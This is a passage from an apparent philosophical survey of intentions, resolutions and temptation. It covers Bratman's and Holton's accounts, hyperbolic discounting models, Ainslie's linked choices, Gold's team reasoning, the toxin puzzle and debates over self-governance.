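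This again makes a resolution depend on a desire, though one about what kind of agent to be. Bruxvoort asks why that desire should survive when Ann's desire for the book doesn't. Liberman answers that people have a separate reason for it, since they care about being effective agents who carry out their plans. Bruxvoort replies that being effective doesn't require keeping every resolution, and that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that a general interest in effectiveness may count for little at the time.

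Holton could borrow Liberman's answer. If a separate reason can sustain a desire, perhaps it can also sustain an intention. Ann might intend not to reconsider because she knows she reasons badly about beer at dinner, and the appeal of the beer doesn't refute this. Liberman would still have an advantage if Ann came to judge that she ought to reconsider, because she could keep the desire without being irrational.

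Some philosophers compare a resolution to a promise to oneself. Promises give people reasons, so the comparison would explain why Ann shouldn't simply go by her judgement at the table. But even a foolish resolution would then give her a reason to carry it out, which Bratman wanted to avoid, and only Ann could complain if she broke her promise. Hinchman denies that an intention binds in this way. He thinks it can be rational for Ann to follow through without owing it to herself.

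Bruxvoort thinks that temptation presents a person with reasons, so her deeper objection is to treating it merely as something to resist. In *Conflicted Rational Animals* (2021), she describes an inclination as an "inchoate grasp" of the value of acting on it. Some temptations are good, such as the temptation to take in a scrawny stray kitten. Ann is right that the second beer would be pleasant, but a real reason can still seem more important than it is. Holton can accept that the pleasure counts for something, because Ann already took it into account when she made her plan.

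### Giving in without changing one's mind

All these accounts assume that Ann is in danger of revising her decision. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) describes a kind of temptation in which the person doesn't revise the decision. In his example, he decides to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He gets to his office a little after nine, answers some emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter, reformats his bibliography and stares at the bookshelf. Shortly before class, he has added one paragraph and a long footnote. He never decided to do something else. Each distraction was only a short break, or something he had to do eventually.

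Schwenkler calls this *temptation to violation*, as opposed to *temptation to indecision*, in which a person is tempted to change her mind. Temptation to violation is possible because decisions often leave open what would count as keeping them. For example, someone can decide to write this morning without deciding how many coffee breaks are too many. Temptation to violation also differs from ordinary akrasia, because the person thinks at each moment that what she is doing is perfectly appropriate.

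If Schwenkler is right, refusing to reconsider doesn't protect against this sort of temptation, because he never reconsidered. Remembering that he would regret abandoning his decision might not help either, since he didn't think he was abandoning it. Ann's plan is less exposed because it specifies a number of beers, but she could still tell herself that topping up the first glass doesn't count. If she had resolved only to drink less, she could break her resolution every night without ever questioning it. Schwenkler thinks that people need practical wisdom to see what their decisions require of them. This makes rational non-reconsideration a partial defence at best, though it doesn't show that Ann is wrong to use it against temptations to change her mind.

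### A plan that has become foolish

A theory that supports Ann's refusal should not also support every refusal to change course. Holton's example of a man who resolves to go without water for two days is a useful test. His thirst is far stronger than he had imagined, and he would be merely stubborn to hold out, even though thirst is exactly the desire he resolved to resist.

Sophistication lets him drink, but for the same reason that it lets Ann have her second beer, so it can't distinguish firmness from stubbornness. Under strong resolution, whether he may drink depends on whether the strength of his thirst counts as unexpected information. If it does, Ann may also abandon her intention on any evening when the beer is more tempting than usual. Otherwise, he may not drink, however thirsty he is.

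Bratman's account handles the thirsty man better. He hardly thought about what his plan would involve, so he has grounds to distrust the way he formed it, and the presumption in favour of keeping it lapses. He will probably also feel on the third day that his suffering was pointless. But if he is stubborn enough to be proud of having held out and ashamed of having given in, his plan meets both parts of the no-regret condition. Hinchman's version has a similar weakness, because such a man might look back and be pleased that he had trusted his resolution.

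Holton builds the distinction into his definition by counting only an unreasonable revision as weakness. This gives the right result but depends heavily on what counts as "unreasonable". A sensible disposition not to reconsider needs exceptions for danger and for plans with little point. The thirsty man also has to notice that an exception applies without first reopening the whole question. Dizziness might be enough to alert him. Noticing would be harder if the only sign were a very strong desire, because the disposition is supposed to withstand strong desires.

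On Liberman's account, how firmly the man holds to his resolution depends on how much he cares about carrying out his plans. The account doesn't by itself explain when he should stop caring. An athlete who trains until she is injured, for example, may want very much to be an effective agent. Bruxvoort can say more simply that the man's thirst gives him an excellent reason to drink. But she also thinks that people weigh reasons badly when they are tempted, so he can't just rely on how strong the reason seems.

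Schwenkler doubts that there is always a clear line between reasonably changing one's mind and giving in, partly because people who give in often believe they are being reasonable. The thirsty man and Ann could both explain themselves by saying that they hadn't realised how much they would want a drink. He would be right to act on that thought, and she would probably be making a mistake, because of what their plans were for and what they would lose by keeping them.

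## Formal models of planning under changing preferences

Ann's preference for a second beer appears at the same point every evening and is gone within hours. Economists and psychologists have built models in which preferences change on such a schedule simply because a reward gets closer. We can use these models to calculate when the opposing preference begins, how strong it is, and what she would lose under different ways of planning.

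The models begin with *discounting*, which means giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it. In a simple form of *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A/(1 + D) now. Suppose Ann can have either a reward of 50 or, a day and a half after the 50 is due, a reward of 100. Their values to her change as the time approaches:

| Time until the 50 is due | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
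|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 day | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Half a day | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| None | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Ten days before the 50 is due, it is worth 50/11 to Ann and the 100 is worth 100/12.5, so she prefers to wait for the 100. When the 50 is due, it is worth its full 50, while the 100 is a day and a half away and worth only 100/2.5, or 40. Her preference flips half a day before the 50 is due, even though she has learned nothing new. An extra day and a half makes little difference on top of a ten-day wait but a large difference when she could have the 50 at once.

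Under *exponential discounting*, Ann's preference doesn't flip, because each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. If each day of waiting leaves 80 per cent of the value, the 100 is worth about 71.6 when the 50 is due. Ten days earlier, the 100 is worth about 7.7 and the 50 about 5.4. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so the 100 is still worth about 1.43 times as much as the 50. If each day of waiting halved the value, Ann would prefer the 50 all along. An exponential discounter can be very impatient, but she never makes a plan that she later wants to abandon merely because time has passed.

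In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1956) considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and keeps reconsidering her plan. He proved, more generally, that if her discounting depends on how far away a date is, she will always confirm her earlier plan only if she discounts at a constant rate. He called this the "harmony case". Caring about particular dates does not in itself make plans unstable. Someone can give extra weight all year to champagne on his birthday, but his plans become unstable if that weight grows out of proportion as the birthday approaches.

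*The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) argues that a forward-looking person should care about her overall well-being at every future date, and that anyone who does so will be inconsistent over time. Roughly, if Ann's well-being on Friday depends partly on how Saturday will go, then on Thursday she counts Saturday twice, once directly and once through Friday. When Friday comes she counts it only once, so Saturday loses weight compared with Friday. If this is right, some conflict between plans and later preferences comes from caring about the future sensibly, so a person outside the harmony case need not care about her future in a defective way. This doesn't show that the conflict has to be as sharp as Ann's.

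### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A *naive* chooser makes the plan she now likes best and assumes that she will carry it out. Ten days ahead, a naive Ann plans to wait for the 100. When the 50 is due, she takes it, and if she faces the same choice next month, she will plan to wait again. Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift.

Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* uses an example from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin to show how much harm naivety can do. A film lover has to miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order, but each Saturday she doubles the value of that night's film. On the first Saturday, she values that night's film at 6 and the next week's at 5, so she puts the report off. She does the same on the second Saturday (10 against 8) and the third (16 against 13). Each time she expects to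 write the report a week later, and she ends up missing the best film.

A *sophisticated* chooser has the same preferences but predicts them correctly. If the film lover is sophisticated, she knows that on the third Saturday she would put the report off and miss the best film. On the second Saturday she would rather lose 10 than 13, so she will write it then. On the first Saturday she therefore compares losing 6 that night with losing 5 a week later, and goes out. Because she predicts her later choices, she sees the best film, but she still delays the report by a week.

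Foresight alone doesn't help Ann, since she predicts that she will take the 50 and then takes it. To get the 100, she needs a commitment device. Strotz begins his article with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses orders his crew to tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens and survive, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Ann could similarly leave the choice to a friend, with instructions to hold out for the 100 even if she later asks for the 50. She has to do this more than half a day before the 50 is due, because after that she will no longer want her friend to make her wait.

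Ten days ahead, she would rather have 57 on the later date than 50 on the earlier one, so she would give up as much as 43 of the 100 for this help, to be sure of the rest. Strotz himself gave up interest by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine. Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self-Control* recounts the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts even when a larger stock would have been cheaper. Strotz thinks people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of what they will want later and what opportunities they will have.

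Without such a device, sophistication can lead to strange results. In an example from Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), a woman wants to watch one episode of a television show during her coffee break. She knows that after one episode she will want another, and she would rather watch none than two. If she is sophisticated, she watches none, even though she prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break.

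A *resolute* chooser plans to wait for the 100 and then waits, so she gets all of it. McClennen defends resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he also discusses Strotz's distinction between naive (or "myopic") and sophisticated choice. In the chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice*, he describes a sophisticated agent who pays someone a modest fee to act for her. She would do better, whatever happened, by acting for herself and saving the fee.

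Naive and sophisticated choosers are both reward-maximising models, and differ only in what they believe about their later choices. Neither has an intention that moves her. Her plan is a prediction of what she will choose, which the naive chooser gets wrong and the sophisticated chooser gets right. A resolute chooser needs some further motive to wait, which the discounting formula doesn't provide. Under that formula, when the 50 is due, waiting is worth 10 less to her than taking it. Perhaps remembering her plan makes the 100 more attractive, in which case she already prefers to wait by the time she acts. Otherwise she acts against her stronger preference, and needs something like the willpower that Holton describes.

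Strotz thought it irrational to keep a plan only because it used to be the best one. McClennen can reply that resolute people do better, but Thoma asks which preferences we should use to judge that. Gauthier's farmers want the same things throughout, so they can use those preferences to judge whether keeping an assurance benefits them. Ann's preferences change. A resolute policy is best by the preferences she has ten days ahead, but it leaves her 10 worse off by those she has when the 50 is due. McClennen is still right that waiting without paying is better than paying to wait, since Ann would agree at every moment. But he lacks a reason why she should prefer waiting to the 50 at the moment of choice.

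Thoma suggests that we stop treating present preferences as the standard of rational action. If Ann has a steadier standard, such as aims that don't change when a reward comes close, waiting may be best by that standard. In that case, she needs no special argument for keeping plans.

### Ainslie's linked choices

Ainslie (2021) looks for the missing motive in Ann's other choices. *Willpower with and without effort* describes resolve as treating a present choice as a test case for many later ones, so that more than the present reward is at stake.

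Suppose Ann will face the same choice four times, five days apart, and expects to choose the same way each time. When the first 50 is due, the four smaller rewards are together worth 50 + 8.33 + 4.55 + 3.13, or about 66.0. The four larger ones are worth 40 + 13.33 + 8 + 5.71, or about 67.0, so Ann now prefers to wait. In the first choice the smaller reward is still worth 10 more, but in the later three the larger reward is worth 5.0, 3.5 and 2.6 more, which adds up to about 11. With only three choices in the series, the smaller rewards would still be worth more in total.

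Linking choices in this way would make no difference to an exponential discounter, because she ranks every pair the same way. In *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie explains that hyperbolic curves have relatively high tails, meaning that value falls slowly at long delays. Distant rewards therefore add a good deal to what is at stake. Ann prefers to wait when she considers the series as a whole, so she doesn't need a separate motive to keep her plan.

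But Ann has a better option than either of these. She could take the 50 today and be patient from then on, which is worth about 77.0. Whatever she does later, taking the 50 today leaves her 10 better off as she values things now. So why should she believe that today's choice is linked to the others?

Ainslie's answer is that people predict their own behaviour partly from what they have just done. If Ann gives in today, she will expect less of herself next time. She will then have less to lose by giving in again, so she is more likely to do it. He calls this *intertemporal bargaining* because each choice affects how far she can rely on herself to cooperate later.

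The longer the series, the less strongly Ann has to believe in the link. Suppose her later choices will be either all patient or all impatient. In the series of four, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that she will be patient later by more than about 90 percentage points. That is close to the belief that Holton thought unreasonable, that a single lapse would ruin everything. With ten choices, the increase needed is only about 51 points, so his objection is weaker against someone considering a long series.

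Ann's rule is also less secure than it looks if the series of choices has a known end. At the second of her four choices, only three are left, and the smaller rewards are together worth more to her than the larger ones, 62.9 to 61.3. She can see this at the start if she works backwards from the end. Her rule therefore works better if it covers an open-ended series, like "never smoke" rather than "don't smoke this week". Even then, she could make an exception by telling herself that today doesn't count because it is her birthday.

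If today's choice only reveals what Ann is like, giving in would be evidence that she will choose badly later, but it wouldn't make her later choices any worse. She would then have no reason to forgo the 50. So Ainslie must also assume that Ann's prediction of her later choices affects them. This is plausible for someone who would be discouraged by a lapse, but it is a psychological claim that the discounting formula doesn't imply.

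### Gold's team of momentary selves

Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Gold likewise divides a person into *timeslices*, or momentary selves, each of whom makes one choice. She uses this only as a model and doesn't claim that people really consist of such parts.

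In one of Gold's examples, Jo can study or rest on each of the two days before an exam. A day of study costs the self who does it 3 and brings 5 to the self who sits the exam. Suppose each self cares about all three selves but counts her own experience double. Each of the first two selves does better by resting, whatever the other does. But two days of study are worth 1 to each of them and two days of rest are worth 0, so both prefer two days of study. They are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if both cooperated.

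Gold's solution comes from *team reasoning*, a theory about groups. Members of a team ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", and then each does her part. Similarly, Jo on the first day can ask what the person over time should do. Studying on both days takes 6 from that person and brings her 10, so she should do it.

As Gold points out, this result comes too easily, because each day of study does more good than harm. A self who simply added up all the selves' interests would therefore study today whatever she expected tomorrow's self to do. People seldom begin a plan they expect to drop, so Gold makes the exam pass-fail. It now brings 10 if Jo studies on both days and nothing otherwise. For the team, two days of study are then worth 4, one day is worth −3 and none is worth 0. If p is the probability that tomorrow's self will also identify with the team, Jo should study today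 if 4p − 3(1 − p) > 0, that is, if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

The pass-fail version depends on the less obvious change that each self now cares only about her own experience. If Jo's selves still cared about one another and merely counted themselves double, then after one day of study she would want to study again, because studying would be worth 1 to her and resting −3. She could foresee this and study on both days without any team reasoning. The example therefore shows how team reasoning could overcome temptation, but only for momentary selves who are more selfish than the ones Gold began with.

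In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) assigns intentions two functions in this model. First, an earlier self can work out the best plan and store it in memory, so that a later self who identifies with the whole person can follow it without working it out again, much as football players follow their coach's instructions. Second, remembering the plan may prompt the later self to identify with the whole person. Unlike in Holton's account, Ann can reconsider at dinner and still refuse the second beer, provided she asks what would be best for the person over time.

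Thoma raises a dilemma for models of this kind. If the momentary selves are one agent, her latest preferences should replace her earlier ones. If they are separate, the self at the dinner table never agreed to cooperate. Gold answers that Ann's latest momentary preferences do replace her earlier ones, while what is best for her as a whole person stays the same. This is a good answer if Ann has a lasting point of view as a whole person, but the model assumes that she does.

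Gold also admits that either choice can be rational. If Ann identifies with her momentary self, drinking is the best means to her ends, and if she identifies with the person over time, refusing is. Reasoning about means can't tell her which to identify with, because her ends depend on the answer. Appealing to the benefits of the larger unit doesn't help either, since it would be hard to explain why she should identify with herself over time and not with all of humanity. Gold thinks the reason must come from elsewhere, such as a person's need for unity in projects that take years.

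### Consistency against payoff in the toxin case

Ann prefers being rich and well throughout, so changing preferences don't cause the toxin puzzle. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, Van Hees and Roy (2007) model the puzzle as a conflict between two requirements on rational agents. They represent a decision as a tree whose branches are the available actions, with a payoff at the end of each path. They give the agent a set of intentions, which includes the outcomes she intends and her plans for reaching them. She is an ideal agent who knows the whole tree, calculates without effort and makes no mistakes.

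Such an agent hardly needs intentions, since she could work out her whole life in advance. But intentions can still help her choose between equally good plans. Van Hees and Roy prove that if her intentions meet the conditions they set, exactly one plan fits all of them and has the highest expected payoff, so her intentions and desires fully agree.

The proof assumes that intentions have no autonomous effects, but in the toxin case the billionaire pays for the intention itself. Van Hees and Roy therefore add an earlier branch at which Ann either forms the intention to drink or doesn't. They consider two requirements:

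- Ann doesn't intend a plan if another plan has a higher payoff, unless she intends that one too.
- If she plans to form the intention to drink, she also plans to drink.

The most profitable plan is to form the intention and then not drink, but this breaks the consistency requirement. Forming the intention and drinking is consistent, but it breaks the payoff requirement because drinking makes her ill and gains her nothing. If she never forms the intention, she is consistent but gets no money. No set of intentions satisfies both requirements. Van Hees and Roy also prove that whenever an agent can choose to form an intention and is later free to act otherwise, some set of payoffs produces the same clash.

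This shows exactly where Gauthier and his critics disagree, but it doesn't settle which requirement Ann should give up. The model also treats forming an intention as a move she can simply make. Kavka denied that people can do this, and if he is right, Ann could never have taken the branch that leads to the million dollars.

### Harmony, management and real minds

Intention and desire agree completely in Strotz's harmony case and in van Hees and Roy's model of intentions without autonomous effects, but both exclude the kind of change that creates temptation. A sophisticated chooser does face temptation, and she can manage it but not eliminate it. She can settle for a plan she will later want to follow, or she can bind herself, as Ulysses did, and still feel the conflicting desire.

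Ainslie and Gold come closer to reconciling intention and desire under temptation. For Ainslie, Ann's desires support her plan once she sees her choices as linked, so the intention needs no force of its own. For Gold, a remembered intention can change whose interests Ann acts on, though her momentary desire may remain. Ainslie's account works only if Ann believes in the link, and Gold's only if she identifies with the person she is over time. Resolute choice would make Ann's action match her intention whatever she then wanted, but the model gives her no motive to act this way.

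None of these models shows how real people think. If Ann waits for the 100, she may discount at a constant rate, see the choice as a test case, reason as a team or have paid a friend to make her wait. *Thinking before Acting* (Roy 2008) treats intentions as inputs to deliberation that can't be reduced to preferences or information, while Strotz's model doesn't use them. Both kinds of model can fit the same choice, so the fit isn't evidence that intentions are separate states.

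Strotz supposed that most people start life overvaluing the near future and that their upbringing teaches them to plan consistently. In some, this training changes what they want, so their desires agree with their plans. Others only learn to act as if they discounted at a constant rate, and their original preferences now and then lead to "splurges, binges, and extravagances". Between binges, they may behave exactly like people whose desires have changed.

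He was less careful when he applied his theory to poor Americans who overspent on payday. He took the overspending as a sign that they planned badly, although the researchers he cited blamed anxiety about low and irregular incomes. His model fit the behaviour, but that didn't rule out the researchers' explanation.

A clear preference reversal can have causes other than discounting. Ann may want a second beer because she can now have it immediately, or because she has just tasted the first. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how long she waits for the second beer while keeping what she has tasted the same.

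## Arguments over whether planning survives the agent's own reflection

A planning agent tries to keep her intentions consistent, to fill in the steps they require, and not to reopen them without good cause. Even if psychologists explained exactly why she follows these norms, she could still ask whether she wants to go on following them. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, asks whether the norms would be stable under a planning agent's own reflection. They have this *reflective stability* if she would still accept them once she understood their benefits and drawbacks for her.

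Ann has some grounds for doubt, because she doesn't hold her desires to norms like those she applies to her plans. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, asks why giving plans a special stability isn't a kind of bad faith. Ann is free to reopen any question she has settled, so when she treats one as closed, she may seem to be pretending that she isn't.

### What a habit of keeping plans is worth

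The optimist's case starts from the benefits of planning for people who have little time to think and need to coordinate with others. Suppose Ann has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds at the box office that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might choose the concert. But she has arranged dinner near the theatre and told a friend where to meet her, so she would have to change those plans too, and might miss the start of both performances.

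In Bratman's terms, Ann would change her mind if she reconsidered, but the better evening might not be worth the effort of working it out. She can't weigh this up every time something unexpected happens, because that would use the time she was trying to save. Instead she relies on habits, such as reconsidering when she can't afford the price but not when it is only slightly higher.

Bratman considers such habits reasonable if their expected long-term effect on satisfying Ann's rational desires is good enough. If she formed her plan reasonably and reasonable habits keep her from reconsidering it, it is reasonable for her to see the play, even if she would have chosen the concert had she decided afresh. This justification is *two-tier* because good consequences justify the habit, which in turn justifies what she does on a particular evening.

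Such habits save Ann time and also make her predictable to her friends and to herself. Someone starting a book, for example, can justify the early sacrifices to herself only if she expects to keep writing. Ann therefore has good reason to approve of her habits in general, but she may still wonder whether to follow them tonight.

### The charge of rule-worship

J. J. C. Smart directed his warning about general rules at rule utilitarians, who judge rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises does the most good overall, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship." Someone who adopted the rule only for the good it does seems to have no reason to follow it when she can see that it does harm.

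Ann faces the same objection if the theatre tickets are twice the expected price, her friend would prefer the concert, and there are good seats left next door. Her general habit of keeping plans may have served her well, but it would be silly to keep this plan just because of that habit. Bratman thinks the problem arises for reflective agents, who want to justify both their general habits and their particular acts. An agent who never sought both justifications could keep her habits without facing this problem, but she would also never consider whether to endorse them.

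Bratman restricts his theory so that Ann's habits settle only the cases that aren't obvious. If it is obvious to her that reconsidering would be worth the trouble, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement, she has to reconsider. Bratman doesn't rely on the claim that every good habit makes an exception for obvious cases, because habits without that exception might sometimes have better consequences.

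McClennen's two-tier view has no such restriction. If a policy of sticking to plans is better overall, a resolute agent follows it even when she sees she would now do better to stop. He argues that Bratman's own theory leads to this conclusion. In his version of the toxin puzzle, the billionaire's machine also checks whether Ann is capable of carrying out her plan, so she can win only if she would really drink the toxin. A policy of sticking to her plans would make her capable of doing so. McClennen regards the million dollars as a benefit of coordinating with her later self, much as she benefits from coordinating with a friend over lunch.

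Bratman agrees that the benefits of coordination count in favour of a habit, but not that they give Ann a reason to drink once she has the money. His restriction suits a reflective agent better, because Ann's endorsement of McClennen's policy would depend on when she thinks about it. She might be delighted to have it at midnight and find it absurd the next afternoon. Bratman allows that the unrestricted view may suit someone designing an artificial planner, since the designer doesn't have to justify each act to the planner.

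The restriction makes temptation harder to deal with. After one beer, Ann may find it obvious that a second is worth having. Bratman's theory then supports keeping her plan only if she has reason to distrust that judgement. She usually does, but someone facing an unfamiliar temptation would get little help from their habits.

### Governing oneself at a time and over time

Bratman came to think that the practical benefits of planning needed a supplement. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, calls the remaining gap a problem of "plan-worship". An agent needs a reason to keep her plan that applies on the particular occasion.

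Bratman's *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* argues that people normally have a reason to keep their intentions consistent and coherent in the particular case, and that this reason comes from *self-governance*, which he understands as guidance by the agent's own practical standpoint. He takes the idea of a standpoint from Harry Frankfurt, who wrote of "where (if anywhere) the person himself stands." Suppose Ann intends to return her library book and knows that she has to take the bus to do so, but doesn't intend to take it. Then there is no clear answer to where she stands on returning the book, so her standpoint can't guide her.

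The case for being coherent at each moment doesn't yet support stability, because someone can be coherent at every moment and still keep changing course. Bratman discusses a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who has to choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. The values behind the two choices are too different to compare, so neither choice is better, and they aren't equally good either. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. He governs himself at each moment, because he acts on something he values both times. But Bratman thinks such "shuffling" makes him less self-governing over time.

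Bratman supports this by comparing one person's planning to people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each fits her plans to the other's. Bratman says that a person who decides in the morning how to answer difficult questions at an interview that evening is likewise, metaphorically, acting "together" with herself. In the morning, she expects to act through the intention she will have later, and in the evening she works out the details to fit what she decided earlier.

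The comparison is only partial, because a person's evening self can't affect their morning self. Bratman finds a closer parallel in several generations building a cathedral. He also rejects McClennen's idea of a bargain between earlier and later selves, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

Temptation makes it harder to combine self-governance at a time with self-governance over time. Suppose Ann resolves in the morning to have one glass of wine at a party, knowing that once there she will think it better to have more. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her present evaluation and so doesn't seem to govern herself at that moment, even though willpower seems to be one of the best examples of governing oneself over time. If she drinks more, she breaks the connection with her earlier plan.

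Bratman's solution is that Ann can have self-governance over time as an end, something she cares about for its own sake. This end is part of her standpoint at the party, so it can shift that standpoint in favour of keeping her resolution, and her evaluation of another glass may then change too. He considers simpler ends, such as steadfastness, but worries that someone who merely wanted her later choices to match her earlier ones would care only about mental tidiness. He also considers Thomas Kelly's suggestion that people can sensibly want their earlier efforts not to have been in vain. That works for someone who has already made sacrifices, but Ann may have done nothing since the morning except decide.

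Other things may matter more to Ann at the party than the end of governing herself, and if they do, her standpoint favours drinking. That end also doesn't support drinking the toxin, which she would later regret, so Bratman can still use his no-regret condition to separate the two cases. He calls the result a "modest plan conservatism".

This closes part of the gap. At the box office, Ann now has a reason to keep her plan that doesn't come from the general usefulness of her habits, though an obviously better evening can outweigh it. At the party, her resolution holds only if she cares enough about governing her own life. Bratman distinguishes ends from intentions partly because people often have ends that they know they can't achieve together, and in this respect ends are like desires. His account therefore resembles Liberman's, on which a desire not to reconsider supports a resolution. The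 optimist can say that intention and desire work together here, but a pessimist will reply that intention still depends on the right desire being strong enough.

### Whether self-governance can carry the argument

Millgram doubts that most people care much about governing themselves. He cites romance novels and thrillers as evidence that many long to be swept away by uncontrollable passion or urgent circumstances. People also have children and take jobs with demanding employers, though both make planning their lives harder. With mobile phones, they have become used to changing their arrangements almost minute by minute.

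Millgram's examples are weaker than they look. Someone may have a child as part of a plan she cares about deeply, and enjoying a thriller doesn't show that she wants to live in one. But Bratman also needs people to care about self-governance enough to keep particular plans, and the examples cast doubt on that. In a note to *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman explains that he is arguing for an end that agents are under rational pressure to adopt if they can already plan and govern themselves over time. He isn't arguing that agents without these capacities should acquire them.

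A better objection of Millgram's concerns a battalion commander carrying out orders. If he intends to take a bridge but neglects a step he knows is necessary, he is irrational in the same way as someone who makes that mistake with her own plan. Self-governance seems the wrong explanation for this irrationality, since other people decide what he does. Bratman could answer that the commander has made obedience his own policy and so has a standpoint from which to act. That is plausible for a loyal officer, but less so for a conscript who follows orders only because he is afraid.

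In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero describes his son, who intends to go on a bike ride and knows that he can go only if he intends to do his chores, but doesn't intend to do them. Bratman would say that there is no fact about where the boy stands on the ride. Brunero agrees that there is no such fact for most incoherent people, but denies that this is true of all of them. The boy might be wholeheartedly set on going and simply fail to think about the chores. If so, self-governance gives him no reason to correct the mistake.

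The other problem is ambivalence. Sally would find an academic career in philosophy fulfilling, but she could give much more to charity if she worked in Silicon Valley. She identifies with both aims and doesn't prefer either career. If people have a weighty reason to have a place where they stand, Sally has a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent. Brunero thinks she has no such reason, because she may simply be responding to good reasons on both sides. Frankfurt calls ambivalence a "disease of the will" that stops people from attaining their goals. Brunero answers that Sally could choose philosophy and succeed at it while still having mixed feelings.

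Bratman has a good reply to this second problem. He already counts Sartre's young man as governing himself at each moment, even though the young man's values remain in conflict. Sally's decision could likewise settle where she stands for practical purposes without changing how she feels about the other career. She can still want that career and endorse her plans, so an intention can be in harmony with the person even if a conflicting desire remains.

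### Whether the norms have any authority

A reason of self-governance may seem to bring back the problem Bratman wanted to avoid, in which deciding to do something foolish creates a reason to do it. In the case of coherence, he can answer that the reason favours having a coherent set of intentions. If Ann intends to rob a library and knows she needs a ladder, she can become coherent by giving up the robbery, so her reason to be coherent doesn't give her a reason to fetch the ladder.

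Setiya objects that some people may be unable to change a particular intention. If Ann couldn't give up the robbery, fetching the ladder would be her only way to become coherent, so a reason for coherence would also be a reason to fetch it. Defenders of Bratman can reply that someone who can't revise an intention isn't governing herself by having it. Fetching the ladder wouldn't make Ann self-governing, so self-governance gives her no reason to fetch it.

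Stability is harder to defend in this way, because a norm of stability is a norm against giving up plans. On Bratman's view, the decision by Sartre's young man to stay with his mother counts in favour of staying. This seems harmless because staying was already a reasonable choice, but it would be more troubling if he had decided on something cruel. Bratman can give a cruel plan some weight and add that other ends will usually outweigh it, but a critic may deny that such a plan deserves any weight.

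Raz and Kolodny regard these norms as a myth. As Millgram explains Raz's view, what matters is whether an end is valuable, not whether someone happens to have it. If returning the book is worthwhile, that is why Ann should take the bus. If it isn't, she does nothing wrong by staying at home, whatever she intended. Kolodny adds that people have no reason to want coherence for its own sake. Brunero quotes him as finding it "outlandish" to rank "psychic tidiness" beside "pleasure, friendship, and knowledge".

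Bratman's best answer is that self-governance is worth wanting in a way that tidiness isn't. Millgram argues that if Bratman treats self-governance as Ann's end and coherence as the means to it, he assumes that people should take the means to their ends, which is part of what Raz disputes. If he appeals instead to the value of self-governance, he needs an argument that it is valuable, and Millgram finds that he mostly just asserts it. Millgram prefers to read him as claiming that unless a planning agent's intentions are coherent, there is no answer to the question of where she stands, and so nothing for a theory of rationality to assess.

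This reading is more effective against Raz because it doesn't assume that having an end matters. But it shows only that a planning agent has to be largely coherent. Ann might be muddled about the library book and still have a clear standpoint on nearly everything else. The sceptic can accept that and continue to deny that her one lapse is a failure in its own right.

Philosophers who explain intention as a kind of belief try to derive the norms of intention from the demand for consistent beliefs. According to Millgram, Bratman answers that people can be mistaken about what they intend, so their beliefs may be consistent while their plans are not, and they still seem irrational.

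Another sceptic, Sergio Tenenbaum, questions whether intentions need separate norms. Bratman quotes his remark that a "synchronic" norm "is not necessarily a time-slice norm", since a norm can apply to a stretch of time and not just an instant. This suggests that a norm of stability may be unnecessary. The ordinary demand to take the means to one's ends could apply to the whole year or more that it takes to write a book. An author who repeatedly abandons her book for other projects never finishes it, so she already violates that demand, and adding that she reconsidered too often may explain nothing further.

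The best reply on Bratman's behalf is to consider someone who changes course only once. Sartre's young man might decide to stay with his mother, then leave her to join the Free French and serve well until the war is over. He has taken the means to the end he finally chose, but Bratman still thinks he has lost something by breaking with his first decision. Some people will agree and think he has let his earlier self down. Others will see an ordinary change of mind and have little need for a separate norm of stability.

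### Velleman on the value of having a will

An agent who accepted all these norms might still wonder whether being able to plan made her better off. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, reports Velleman's doubts that it does. Velleman understands the will as the ability to make up one's mind before acting, and compares it to a magic wand. He writes that "Being a magician isn't better than being an ordinary human, just different," and points to fairy tales, where anyone who thinks a wand is a pure blessing ends up sadder and wiser.

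Velleman concentrates on decisions people make immediately before acting, such as deciding to take a cookie someone unexpectedly offers. The decision makes the action reflective instead of automatic, but it isn't obvious that this leaves the person better off. Ferrero considers intentions for the more distant future separately, and argues that they are valuable mainly because they make new kinds of activity possible, not because they help people get more of what they already want.

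He imagines an agent that behaves like a bacterium in a sugar solution, always moving towards the highest concentration nearby. It eventually reaches the source without ever aiming to, and if it stopped halfway, it would have completed half the journey. But if the builders of a stone arch stop before placing the keystone, the arch may collapse. Each stage of their work contributes only through its place in the whole, so they have to keep the whole in mind.

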